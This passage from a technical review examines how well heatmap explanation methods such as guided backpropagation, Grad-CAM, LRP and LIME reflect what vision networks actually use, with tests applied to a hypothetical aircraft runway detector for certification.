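which is a scaled copy of the patch. In a true gradient, the connecting weights are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones. The copies then add up, and the picture reappears whichever output the analyst chose to explain.

The averaging works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues recovered a recognisable image of a cat with 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but got only noise when they replaced the filters with 4,096 fully connected units.

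Training changes the guided-backpropagation map somewhat. Early filters learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear and the map looks like the photograph with its plain background removed. But when Nie and colleagues gave the VGG-16 classifier trained convolutional layers and random final layers, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided-backpropagation map hardly changed.

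Sixt and colleagues found a similar problem in other methods that alter the backward pass, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the units of each layer. Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Repeating this multiplication brings different starting scores closer to the same proportions.

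In a simple example, each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its score to the unit behind it and one third to the other. Scores of (1, 0) become (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), then (0.52, 0.48). Starting from (0, 1) gives the mirror image, and after five layers both are within 0.003 of (0.5, 0.5). The map then barely depends on the output it was supposed to explain, so the maps for a runway's left and right corners would look the same.

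Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the affected methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was close to 1, meaning the two maps were nearly identical. For the rest, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) avoids this problem because it lets positive and negative scores mix. Gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not have it either.

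New methods can still fail randomisation tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a variant called SplitLRP barely changed when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as representing the information the network used rather than a score for each input. But a certifier would still need to know how the final layers used that information.

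### The dispute over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit sits alone on an empty background, so a random network's map and a correct map of the trained network may both highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed.

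Their evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that a test result for a method applies only to the task and images used. It is also consistent with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, since training on the new task probably changed which patches the convolutional layers let through. The runway often has the sharpest edges in an approach image, so a fair test for a landing network should include scenes with roads, taxiways or rivers.

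Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the mixed result for integrated gradients to its multiplication step. When they left the step out, the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half. On a text classifier, the maps became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the step, because summing the scores within each word largely cancels the input's pattern. They recommend comparing maps with and without the step.

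The most detailed criticism of randomisation tests comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on randomisation tests, identified influential regions better than gradients or integrated gradients did. This is only partial evidence in its favour, because an edge detector might also do well on photographs of a single object. However, the result shows that randomisation and blurring tests can rank methods in opposite orders.

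Part of the reason is that similarity measures reward noise. For two maps *A* and *B*, one factor of the SSIM is

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is the covariance between the maps, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor small. A speckled gradient map therefore gets a good score partly because it is speckled.

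Randomising from the output backwards also preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of sky, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave that patch dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of signals reach a randomised unit and one group is five times as strong. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has only about a 6 per cent chance of exceeding it.

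Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of the classifier ResNet-34 and found that its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation barely changed, as it should when the outputs are so similar. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but is unsuitable for ranking the methods that pass.

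Hedström and colleagues proposed a revised version in 2024. According to *REPEAT* (2024), the original test can take a great deal of computing, and the efficient version compares only the trained network with a completely random one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (complexity of random network's map − complexity of trained network's map) / complexity of trained network's map

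A high positive score is good, because a random network should produce a more disordered map than a trained one. This avoids measuring the similarity of two maps, and so avoids the problem of partly randomised networks. However, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the image for a random VGG-16 and only some patches for the trained one. On many images the random network's map would presumably be more complex, so guided backpropagation could pass the test.

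### Detectors, driving networks and vision transformers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image, as explanations of the class and box coordinates predicted by three detectors. The results depended more on the detector than on the method, and also varied between classes of object. The methods had few problems with EfficientDet-D0. An applicant therefore cannot rely on a pass obtained with a different detector, or with the same detector on a different class of object.

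*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applied cascading randomisation to road-driving networks. For a steering network, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.44 partway through and was 0.56 once all the weights were random. The paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the weights. It attributes the remaining resemblance, which is still considerable at 0.56, to the geometry of the input. For YOLOP, a network that performs several driving tasks at once, the randomised maps were nearly constant. A constant map has no ranking, so the correlation was undefined.

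Results for vision transformers depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9 per cent, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but this measure is misleading for smooth maps with no negative scores. Two unrelated maps whose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

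*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found low similarity after randomisation, though the ordinary correlation was higher than the rank correlation. The result also depends on which layers are randomised. In one example from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the rank correlation was 0.02 after cascading randomisation down to the fourth layer, but 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

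### Running the test on a runway detector

To test an attribution method on its own runway detector, an engineering team could choose a few hundred approach images at different distances and fix all the method's settings, such as the baseline and the random masks, so that only the network changes.

The team must then decide what to explain, because a randomised detector won't output the original box. Many detectors have a fixed set of output slots, so with a gradient method the team can use the slot that produced the runway box and explain its runway score and each of its four coordinates separately. D-RISE can keep the original box as its target, but if no proposal from the randomised network comes near that box, every mask scores about zero and the map is blank.

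Next, the team replaces the weights with fresh draws from the distribution used to initialise them, working from the output layers back to the first layer. At each stage it makes perhaps ten different draws, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues did, and also records how much the explained output changed. A second run should start from the layers nearest the image, which Binder and colleagues suggest may be more informative because it removes the strong early signals.

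The label test requires training another detector on images that are each paired with the runway box from a different image. The runway tends to appear in similar parts of the picture across landing approaches, so a shuffled box could still be roughly right. The team should swap boxes only between images whose boxes don't overlap.

For each image, the team compares the trained and randomised maps using signed rank correlation and the overlap between their top tenths of pixels. It should do this both for the whole image and for a window around the runway, because a distant runway covers so few pixels that a map could change completely there with almost no effect on the whole-image result.

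Rank correlations between coarse maps need to be averaged over many images. A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid has only 49 scores, and the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of 49 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A correlation of 0.25 on a single image would therefore be weak evidence that the two maps are related.

Two controls help with interpretation. Running a method that uses random samples twice on the trained network, with different samples, shows how well its maps agree when nothing has changed. Comparing the maps with an edge detector's output shows how much of them the image alone could explain. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical pass mark, so the team would have to fix one before looking at the results. If repeated runs correlate at 0.95, reasonable rules might be:

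| Result after randomisation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The output changes, rank correlation falls to about 0.1 and overlap is near 10 per cent | Pass |
| The output changes but rank correlation stays near 0.9 | Fail |
| Neither the output nor the map changes much | Inconclusive, so randomise more layers |
| The map is blank or constant | Inconclusive, so choose another target or method |

A correlation of 0.56, like the steering network's, falls between the first two rows. The team could cite it as evidence of some dependence on the weights, but should check whether the remaining resemblance is on the runway.

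It is unclear whether any published aviation study has run this test. The 2026 driving experiments are a useful precedent because steering, like the position of a runway corner, is a continuous output.

### Why a pass does not show faithfulness

A faithful map must change when the network's use of the image changes, so a method whose maps stay the same while the output changes has failed to explain that output. A change in the maps does not show that the method is faithful, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

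A programming error that reversed the sign of every score would affect the trained and randomised maps equally, so their correlation would not change and the method would still pass. An error that shifted every map 30 pixels to the left would barely change the correlation, although it could move the highlight from the runway to the grass. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would also pass.

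Designers can also modify a method so that it passes. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, multiplied each pixel by its gradient for every class and kept a pixel only if the chosen class had the most extreme score of the appropriate sign. In a random network with *k* classes, a given class has the most extreme score at only about 1/*k* of the pixels, so the map is almost blank and no longer resembles the original. They give theoretical reasons to think that the remaining scores are informative for a trained network, but the method would pass even if they were not, because the random network's map would still be nearly blank. The modification also doesn't help with a detector whose only class is "runway", since there are no other classes to compare scores with.

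Distinguishing a trained network from a random one is also easy. A certifier needs to distinguish two trained networks, one that uses the runway and one that uses a hillside. A method could give both networks maps quite unlike a random network's and still highlight the runway in both. Detecting that error requires tests with planted shortcuts, where engineers know in advance what each network relies on.

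## Experiments with known shortcuts and known answers

Researchers can judge whether a heatmap is correct only if they already know what the network uses. They usually ensure this by planting a shortcut in the training data or disconnecting the network from part of the image.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known success for heatmaps involved a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older kind of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. Both recognised horses accurately on test images. But heatmaps drawn with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, and mainly the lower left corner for the older model. About a fifth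 of the horse photographs had a photographer's source tag in that corner.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's horse score and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This evidence doesn't depend on whether LRP is faithful, since they used the heatmap only to choose what to edit. Test accuracy hadn't revealed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that validation and test sets often share the training data's shortcuts.

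The neural network had a shortcut too. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing it, and found it only when they used a program to group similar heatmaps. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders of the image, where software had added padding to make the picture square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. A runway detector that pads its camera images could learn a similar shortcut, and an engineer who looks at heatmaps one by one could miss it.

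*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out a weakness of combining maps across a dataset, which is that doing so assumes the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds a statistical test, which most earlier heatmap studies of shortcuts lacked. It divides images into fixed blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings between networks. A tag or a padded border stays in the same place, but a hillside moves across the image as the aircraft approaches, so its attribution scores could be spread over many blocks.

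### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Finding a shortcut is harder when the analyst doesn't know what to look for and has no image that contains the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

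They then checked whether each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how many moved into that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every class and each of the three signals.

The attribution methods were gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the ideal map highlights the tag and nothing else:

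| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

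The first row shows that when the analyst has images with the tag, all four methods highlight the tag if the network relies on it, and guided backpropagation does so best.

The second row shows the case of an analyst who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation produces similar maps for the two networks, so the maps would not alert the analyst to the fault. The other methods' maps differ more, but in practice an engineer has no normal network for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut.

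The last row measures false alarms. The normal network ignores the tag, yet its maps are still fairly similar to a map of the tag alone. The plain gradient did worse on dog breeds, where its map for the normal network resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than its map for the spurious network did (0.71). An engineer who saw a bright patch on the tag could not have told which network had produced the map.

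All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the analyst knew about it. Of the planted signals, this one is most like the haze and colour grading that concern Valentin and colleagues in landing images.

SSIM tends to give noisy maps low similarity scores, and a similarity of 0.65 does not mean that a method finds 65 per cent of shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare the explanations of spurious and normal networks, and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Still, a statistical difference between two sets of maps would help an applicant only if engineers could recognise it without a normal network for comparison.

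A heatmap cannot highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when its absence caused the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of sheep with an artificial patch added. The network learned to rely on the patch and often classified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause on a misclassified test image because that image contained no patch. If a landing network fails at a new airfield because a familiar hillside is missing, a heatmap of the failed approach has the same limitation. Engineers would also need heatmaps of the training approaches.

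Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using attribution to confirm a shortcut that the analyst already suspects. The analyst needs images that contain the suspected feature and must apply the method to the output that the feature affects. In a landing network, for example, a hillside that shifts the distance estimate may not appear in the attribution map for the sideways position estimate.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

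Planted shortcuts leave some doubt about the correct heatmap, because a network that relies on a tag may also use other parts of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) removed most of this doubt in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building a network that cannot use a known part of the image. They tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods, all of which make heatmaps by combining a network's feature maps.

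They started from the VGG16 classifier, whose convolutional layers end in feature maps of 14 by 14 cells that feed a fully connected layer. They permanently set all weights from the bottom nine rows of cells to zero, then trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neighbouring cells cover overlapping parts of the image, so some of the lower image still reaches the upper rows, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of its area, cannot affect the output at all. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of images, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

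The test images each showed two animals of the same species, one in the visible part and one in the blind part. One set of 100 joined real photographs and another set of 100 came from an image generator. Seven of the eight methods highlighted the animal that the network could not see. The researchers measured this as the magnitude of the map in the blind region (the square root of the summed squares of its scores) divided by the magnitude of the whole map:

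| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

A uniform map would score √0.24, or 49 per cent. Grad-CAM scores better than that, so it does concentrate on the visible region, though far from perfectly. EigenCAM scores worse.

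This happens because Grad-CAM applies a single weight to each entire feature map. If the network uses fur in the upper half of the image, Grad-CAM also highlights fur in the lower half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image contains any detail, including the part the network cannot use.

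HiResCAM avoids the error by weighting each cell separately, but it makes the opposite error. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although the network could get some information from more than half of that area. A certifier who relied on HiResCAM could wrongly conclude that the network ignored everything there.

In a landing network, the same error could produce a reassuring but wrong heatmap that highlights the runway edges when the network uses only the horizon. A landing network has no deliberately severed connections, but its later layers might not use every cell of a feature map in the same way.

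### Images built from removable parts

Synthetic benchmarks provide a more detailed answer, with an importance score for each part of an object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer renders the birds, so it can redraw any picture without the beak, showing the background behind it. The resulting drop in the network's output measures the beak's importance.

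Networks can react unpredictably to images unlike those in training, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts, such as the beak, among the 50,000 training images. For these birds, they counted every species consistent with the remaining parts as correct.

The evaluation used six tests. One compared the score an explanation gave each part with the measured drop in the network's output when that part was removed. Others checked whether keeping only the highlighted parts preserved the answer, whether removing them changed it, and whether explanations for two species highlighted the parts specific to each.

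Removing one part at a time is only one way to measure importance. In the two-cue runway network, either the marking or the edge was enough on its own, so removing one cue at a time gives both an importance of zero. If those zeros were used as the correct answers, occlusion would pass and Shapley values would fail, even though each method correctly computes what it is defined to measure. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

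Grid tests need no rendering. The researcher joins photographs of different classes into one picture, asks for an explanation of one class, and measures how much of the heatmap falls on the matching photograph. In a grid of four, a random map would score about 25 per cent. However, Hesse and colleagues warn that such a grid may be unlike anything in the training data, and that the network may have used the other photographs, perhaps as evidence against their own classes. The test also doesn't measure how a method ranks features inside the matching photograph, but a landing engineer needs to distinguish a painted edge from the grass within a single image.

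Some benchmarks define the correct attribution by how researchers made the data, while others define it by what the network does with the data, and these definitions can conflict. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes XAI-TRIS, in which each 64 by 64 image contains a Tetris-like shape of four blocks against random noise. The shape determines the class, so the answer key contains only the shape's pixels. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), current attribution methods do not highlight the shapes consistently, and edge detectors sometimes outperform these methods.

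Some of these apparent failures may be faithful explanations. In one version of XAI-TRIS, neighbouring pixels share noise. If one pixel contains the shape plus noise and a background pixel contains only the same noise, a good network can subtract the second from the first to recover the shape. The background pixel carries no information about the class on its own, but the network depends on it, so a faithful map should highlight it. A landing network might similarly use the brightness of the sky to judge whether a pale strip is paint or sunlit concrete.

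Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, explicitly judge explanations against the network's behaviour, even if the network relies on a spurious correlation. This is the right standard for faithfulness. Engineers have to decide separately, from their knowledge of the task, whether the network should use the sky.

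### Deletion, insertion and retraining

The correct heatmap for a real approach image is unknown, so researchers often score heatmaps by removing or restoring pixels. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, which should make the output rise quickly if the heatmap is accurate.

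The two-cue network's input can also include an irrelevant patch of grass. If a heatmap ranks the marking first, the edge second and the grass last, deleting them in that order gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. With a heatmap that ranks the grass first, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. The first map correctly gets the better (lower) score. But swapping the marking and the edge in the first map would not change its score, so the test cannot show whether the map ranked those two correctly.

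When pixels are removed from a real photograph, something has to replace them, as with occlusion. A network trained on approach images has probably never been trained on one with a grey area where the runway threshold should be. Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to separate the effect of losing an important feature from the effect of damaging the image. The shape of the grey area can also reveal what was removed, since a grey area in the shape of a runway still looks like a runway.

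Researchers have tried several remedies. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares methods using black, mean-coloured and blurred fillings. Another score, Remove and Debias (ROAD), blends removed pixels into their surroundings with a little noise. It removes a fraction *k* of the pixels in two ways and averages the difference:

ROAD = average over *k* of [*f*(least relevant pixels removed) − *f*(most relevant pixels removed)]

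Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used fractions from 20 to 80 per cent. They also tested the scores on deliberately useless heatmaps. One, uniform except for two pixels, did about as well as real methods on Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence is lost when only the highlighted regions are kept. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect result on this score because it removes nothing from the image. ROAD gave the useless maps low scores.

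Domeniconi and colleagues placed simple shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the class, so they could assume that a network with about 99 per cent accuracy was using the shape. Average Drop agreed least with this known answer. ROAD agreed better, though it uses only the order of the pixels, not the size of their scores.

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by removing the highest-scoring pixels from the whole dataset and training a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not find elsewhere. ROAR therefore tests the data more than the original network. If the threshold markings were removed from every image, a retrained network could learn to use the runway edges and remain just as accurate, even if the original had relied entirely on the markings. This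 makes retraining scores poor evidence for a certifier, who has to judge the network that will fly.

A deletion score for a landing network would also need a new definition, because a predicted corner coordinate does not fall towards zero as the evidence disappears. Engineers could record how many pixels the predicted corner moves, though a large movement might again come from the damage to the image.

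*Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025), from a student project hosted by DLR, the German aerospace centre, tested attribution methods on a detector of vehicles seen from above. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM highlighted the wrong places. A modified HiResCAM, which traced the pixels that fed into each cell, matched or beat masking methods that needed 1,000 to 5,000 runs per explanation on a combined insertion and deletion score. Its maps highlighted vehicle roofs, shadows and surroundings. The score supports the claim that these regions affect the detector, though the result may depend on how removed pixels were filled in.

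### How the methods rank in 2026

No attribution method is consistently the best. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs. For each classifier, they ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel in the attribution map fell inside a box around the object. The correlation between two classifiers' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.17 between a conventional convolutional network and one of the newer transformers.

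The box test is also very easy. The objects were large and central, so a random pixel fell inside the box about 60 per cent of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore measured what share of each map's total score fell within the object's exact outline:

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (transformer with linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
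| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Random map | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image. It matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight classifiers. No method exceeded 0.60 on any classifier, so on average at least 40 per cent of each method's attribution fell outside the object.

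This is still a test of plausibility, because Nishankar and colleagues did not know what their classifiers used. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a faithful map should highlight the sky and would score badly on this test. They also computed a standard faithfulness score by hiding random sets of pixels and checking whether the output fell more when the hidden pixels had higher attribution scores. Every method averaged close to zero, and a statistical test could not distinguish them. Each set contained less than 1 per cent of the image, and they used only 20 sets per image to save time, so the score may have been too noisy to reveal real differences.

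Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach, in which the correct answers are known, to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They tested nine widely used methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, and report significant limitations. An applicant therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking. The engineers would have to test candidate methods on their own landing network, or on copies of it with planted shortcuts.

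### What a clean heatmap is worth

Suppose engineers make heatmaps for a finished landing network and find nothing suspicious. How much this should reassure them depends on how often the method finds real shortcuts, how often it raises false alarms, and how likely a shortcut was to begin with. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Assume that one network in ten has a serious shortcut. The method flags half of the networks that have one, and wrongly flags a tenth of those that do not. Out of 1,000 networks, the results would be:

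| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No shortcut | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | **140** | **860** | **1,000** |

A clean result lowers the chance of a shortcut from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent (50 of the 860 networks with clean results). A flag raises it to 36 per cent (50 of 140), which is a good reason to edit the suspicious feature out of some images and run the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

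A single clean result would lower the chance to 1 per cent only if the method detected about 92 per cent of shortcuts at the same false-alarm rate. If it detected only 10 per cent, a clean result would provide no evidence, because networks with and without shortcuts would pass equally often. The real detection rate for a shortcut like the blurred background may be close to 10 per cent.

Repeating the test with other methods helps only if they miss different shortcuts. At the same rates, a second clean result from a fully independent method would lower the chance of a shortcut to 3.3 per cent. But if both methods miss anything spread across the whole image, a second clean map is little evidence against that kind of shortcut. More maps of the same network from the same method have the same limitation.

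Engineers could measure the two rates by training, for example, 100 copies of the landing network with planted shortcuts and 100 without, and having reviewers judge the heatmaps without knowing which networks had the shortcuts. If the reviewers flagged 50 of the 100 flawed networks, the true detection rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of a shortcut after a clean result would then be between 4.7 and 6.9 per cent. These rates would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, and engineers can plant only shortcuts they have thought of.

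## Stability, disagreement and manipulation

Detection rates measured with planted shortcuts apply only to the procedure engineers used to make the heatmaps. If another random seed, baseline or method would give a different heatmap for the same landing image, a regulator needs to know how the applicant arrived at the one in the file.

### Renumbering the pixels

Software can pass a camera image to a network as brightness values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, and this choice need not affect the output. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a handwritten-digit classifier on the first encoding, then made a second network for the other encoding by adjusting only the constants added in the first layer. The two networks gave identical outputs. Gradients and guided backpropagation also gave identical maps for both networks, but a method that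 multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value gave different maps.

Suppose a network with a one-pixel input computes 2*x*, where *x* is 0 for black and 1 for white. A second network receives *x* − 1 and computes 2(*x* − 1) + 2, which gives the same output.

| Pixel | Gradient × value, first network | Gradient × value, second network |
|---|---|---|
| White threshold marking | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
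| Black asphalt | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × (−1) = −2 |

Integrated gradients has the same problem if the analyst uses zero as the baseline, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues found that using the darkest value in the data as the baseline removed the discrepancy. The discrepancy returned when they added a chequered pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it. The pattern then appeared in the heatmap.

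This problem arises partly from how the analyst specified the baseline. Integrated gradients uses only the difference between the image and the baseline, so adding the same pattern to both would leave the scores unchanged. An applicant should therefore specify the baseline as an image and convert it in the same way as the camera images whenever the aircraft's software rescales its inputs.

### Changes too small to see

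In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to 512 photographs that would move the heatmap as far as possible without being visible to people or changing the classifier's answer. In one case, the highlight moved from a lorry to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was harder to disturb than plain gradients or DeepLIFT, but all three methods were vulnerable.

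Nobody is likely to tamper with an applicant's test images in this way, so the result for random noise matters more. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 256, fewer than 30 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top thousand, but the overall shape of the maps did not change much. Camera noise might therefore make individual pixel scores unreliable while leaving a broad highlight over the runway intact. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), slight noise on handwritten digits sometimes changed LIME and occlusion maps dramatically, even though it barely changed the classifier's output.

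Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose which heatmap the altered image would produce. They adjusted a photograph of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a photograph of a cat. This worked for all six methods they tried, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The classifier's predicted class never changed, and its output probabilities typically changed by about a thousandth.

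An unstable heatmap can still be faithful. For example, a network might output the stronger of two cues, max(*m*, *h*), where *m* is the threshold marking and *h* is a hillside. If *m* is 0.80 and *h* is 0.79, the gradient assigns all the credit to the marking. If noise changes them to 0.79 and 0.80, the output is still 0.80, but all the credit goes to the hillside. Both maps correctly describe how the network responds to tiny changes, and Ghorbani and colleagues also trace the fragility to the network rather than the method. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero shifts all the credit in the same way. Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.405 for the marking and 0.395 for the hillside to 0.395 and 0.405.

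A certifier who saw only the first gradient map would not learn about the hillside. Engineers should therefore make maps for several noisy copies of an image, or for neighbouring video frames, and investigate any region that appears in some of them.

### Repeating the same method

Because LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, two runs on the same image can give different scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measures this by averaging the rank correlation over every pair of runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a related measure for ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed. Agreement for the ten most important superpixels was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88, so the main features were fairly stable, but superpixels with neighbouring ranks could swap places.

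The number of samples largely determines how often LIME ranks two superpixels in the wrong order. Suppose their true scores are 0.050 and 0.045, each sample is a copy of the image with a random half of the superpixels hidden, and LIME's linear fit typically misses the network's output by 0.1. With 1,000 equally weighted samples, LIME gets the order wrong about 29 per cent of the time. With 10,000, this falls to about 4 per cent. An applicant can increase the number of samples until the scores settle. For ACAS Xu, KernelSHAP can run every combination of inputs, which removes the randomness.

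Taking more samples doesn't remove the effect of the analyst's other choices, such as the superpixels and the baseline. In *Inpainting Insights*, two variants of LIME that replace hidden superpixels with realistic scenery had lower agreement between runs, at 0.852 and 0.723. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, counts both variation between methods and variation between settings of one method as disagreement. It also warns that explanations that agree closely "can still be jointly wrong".

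### When methods disagree

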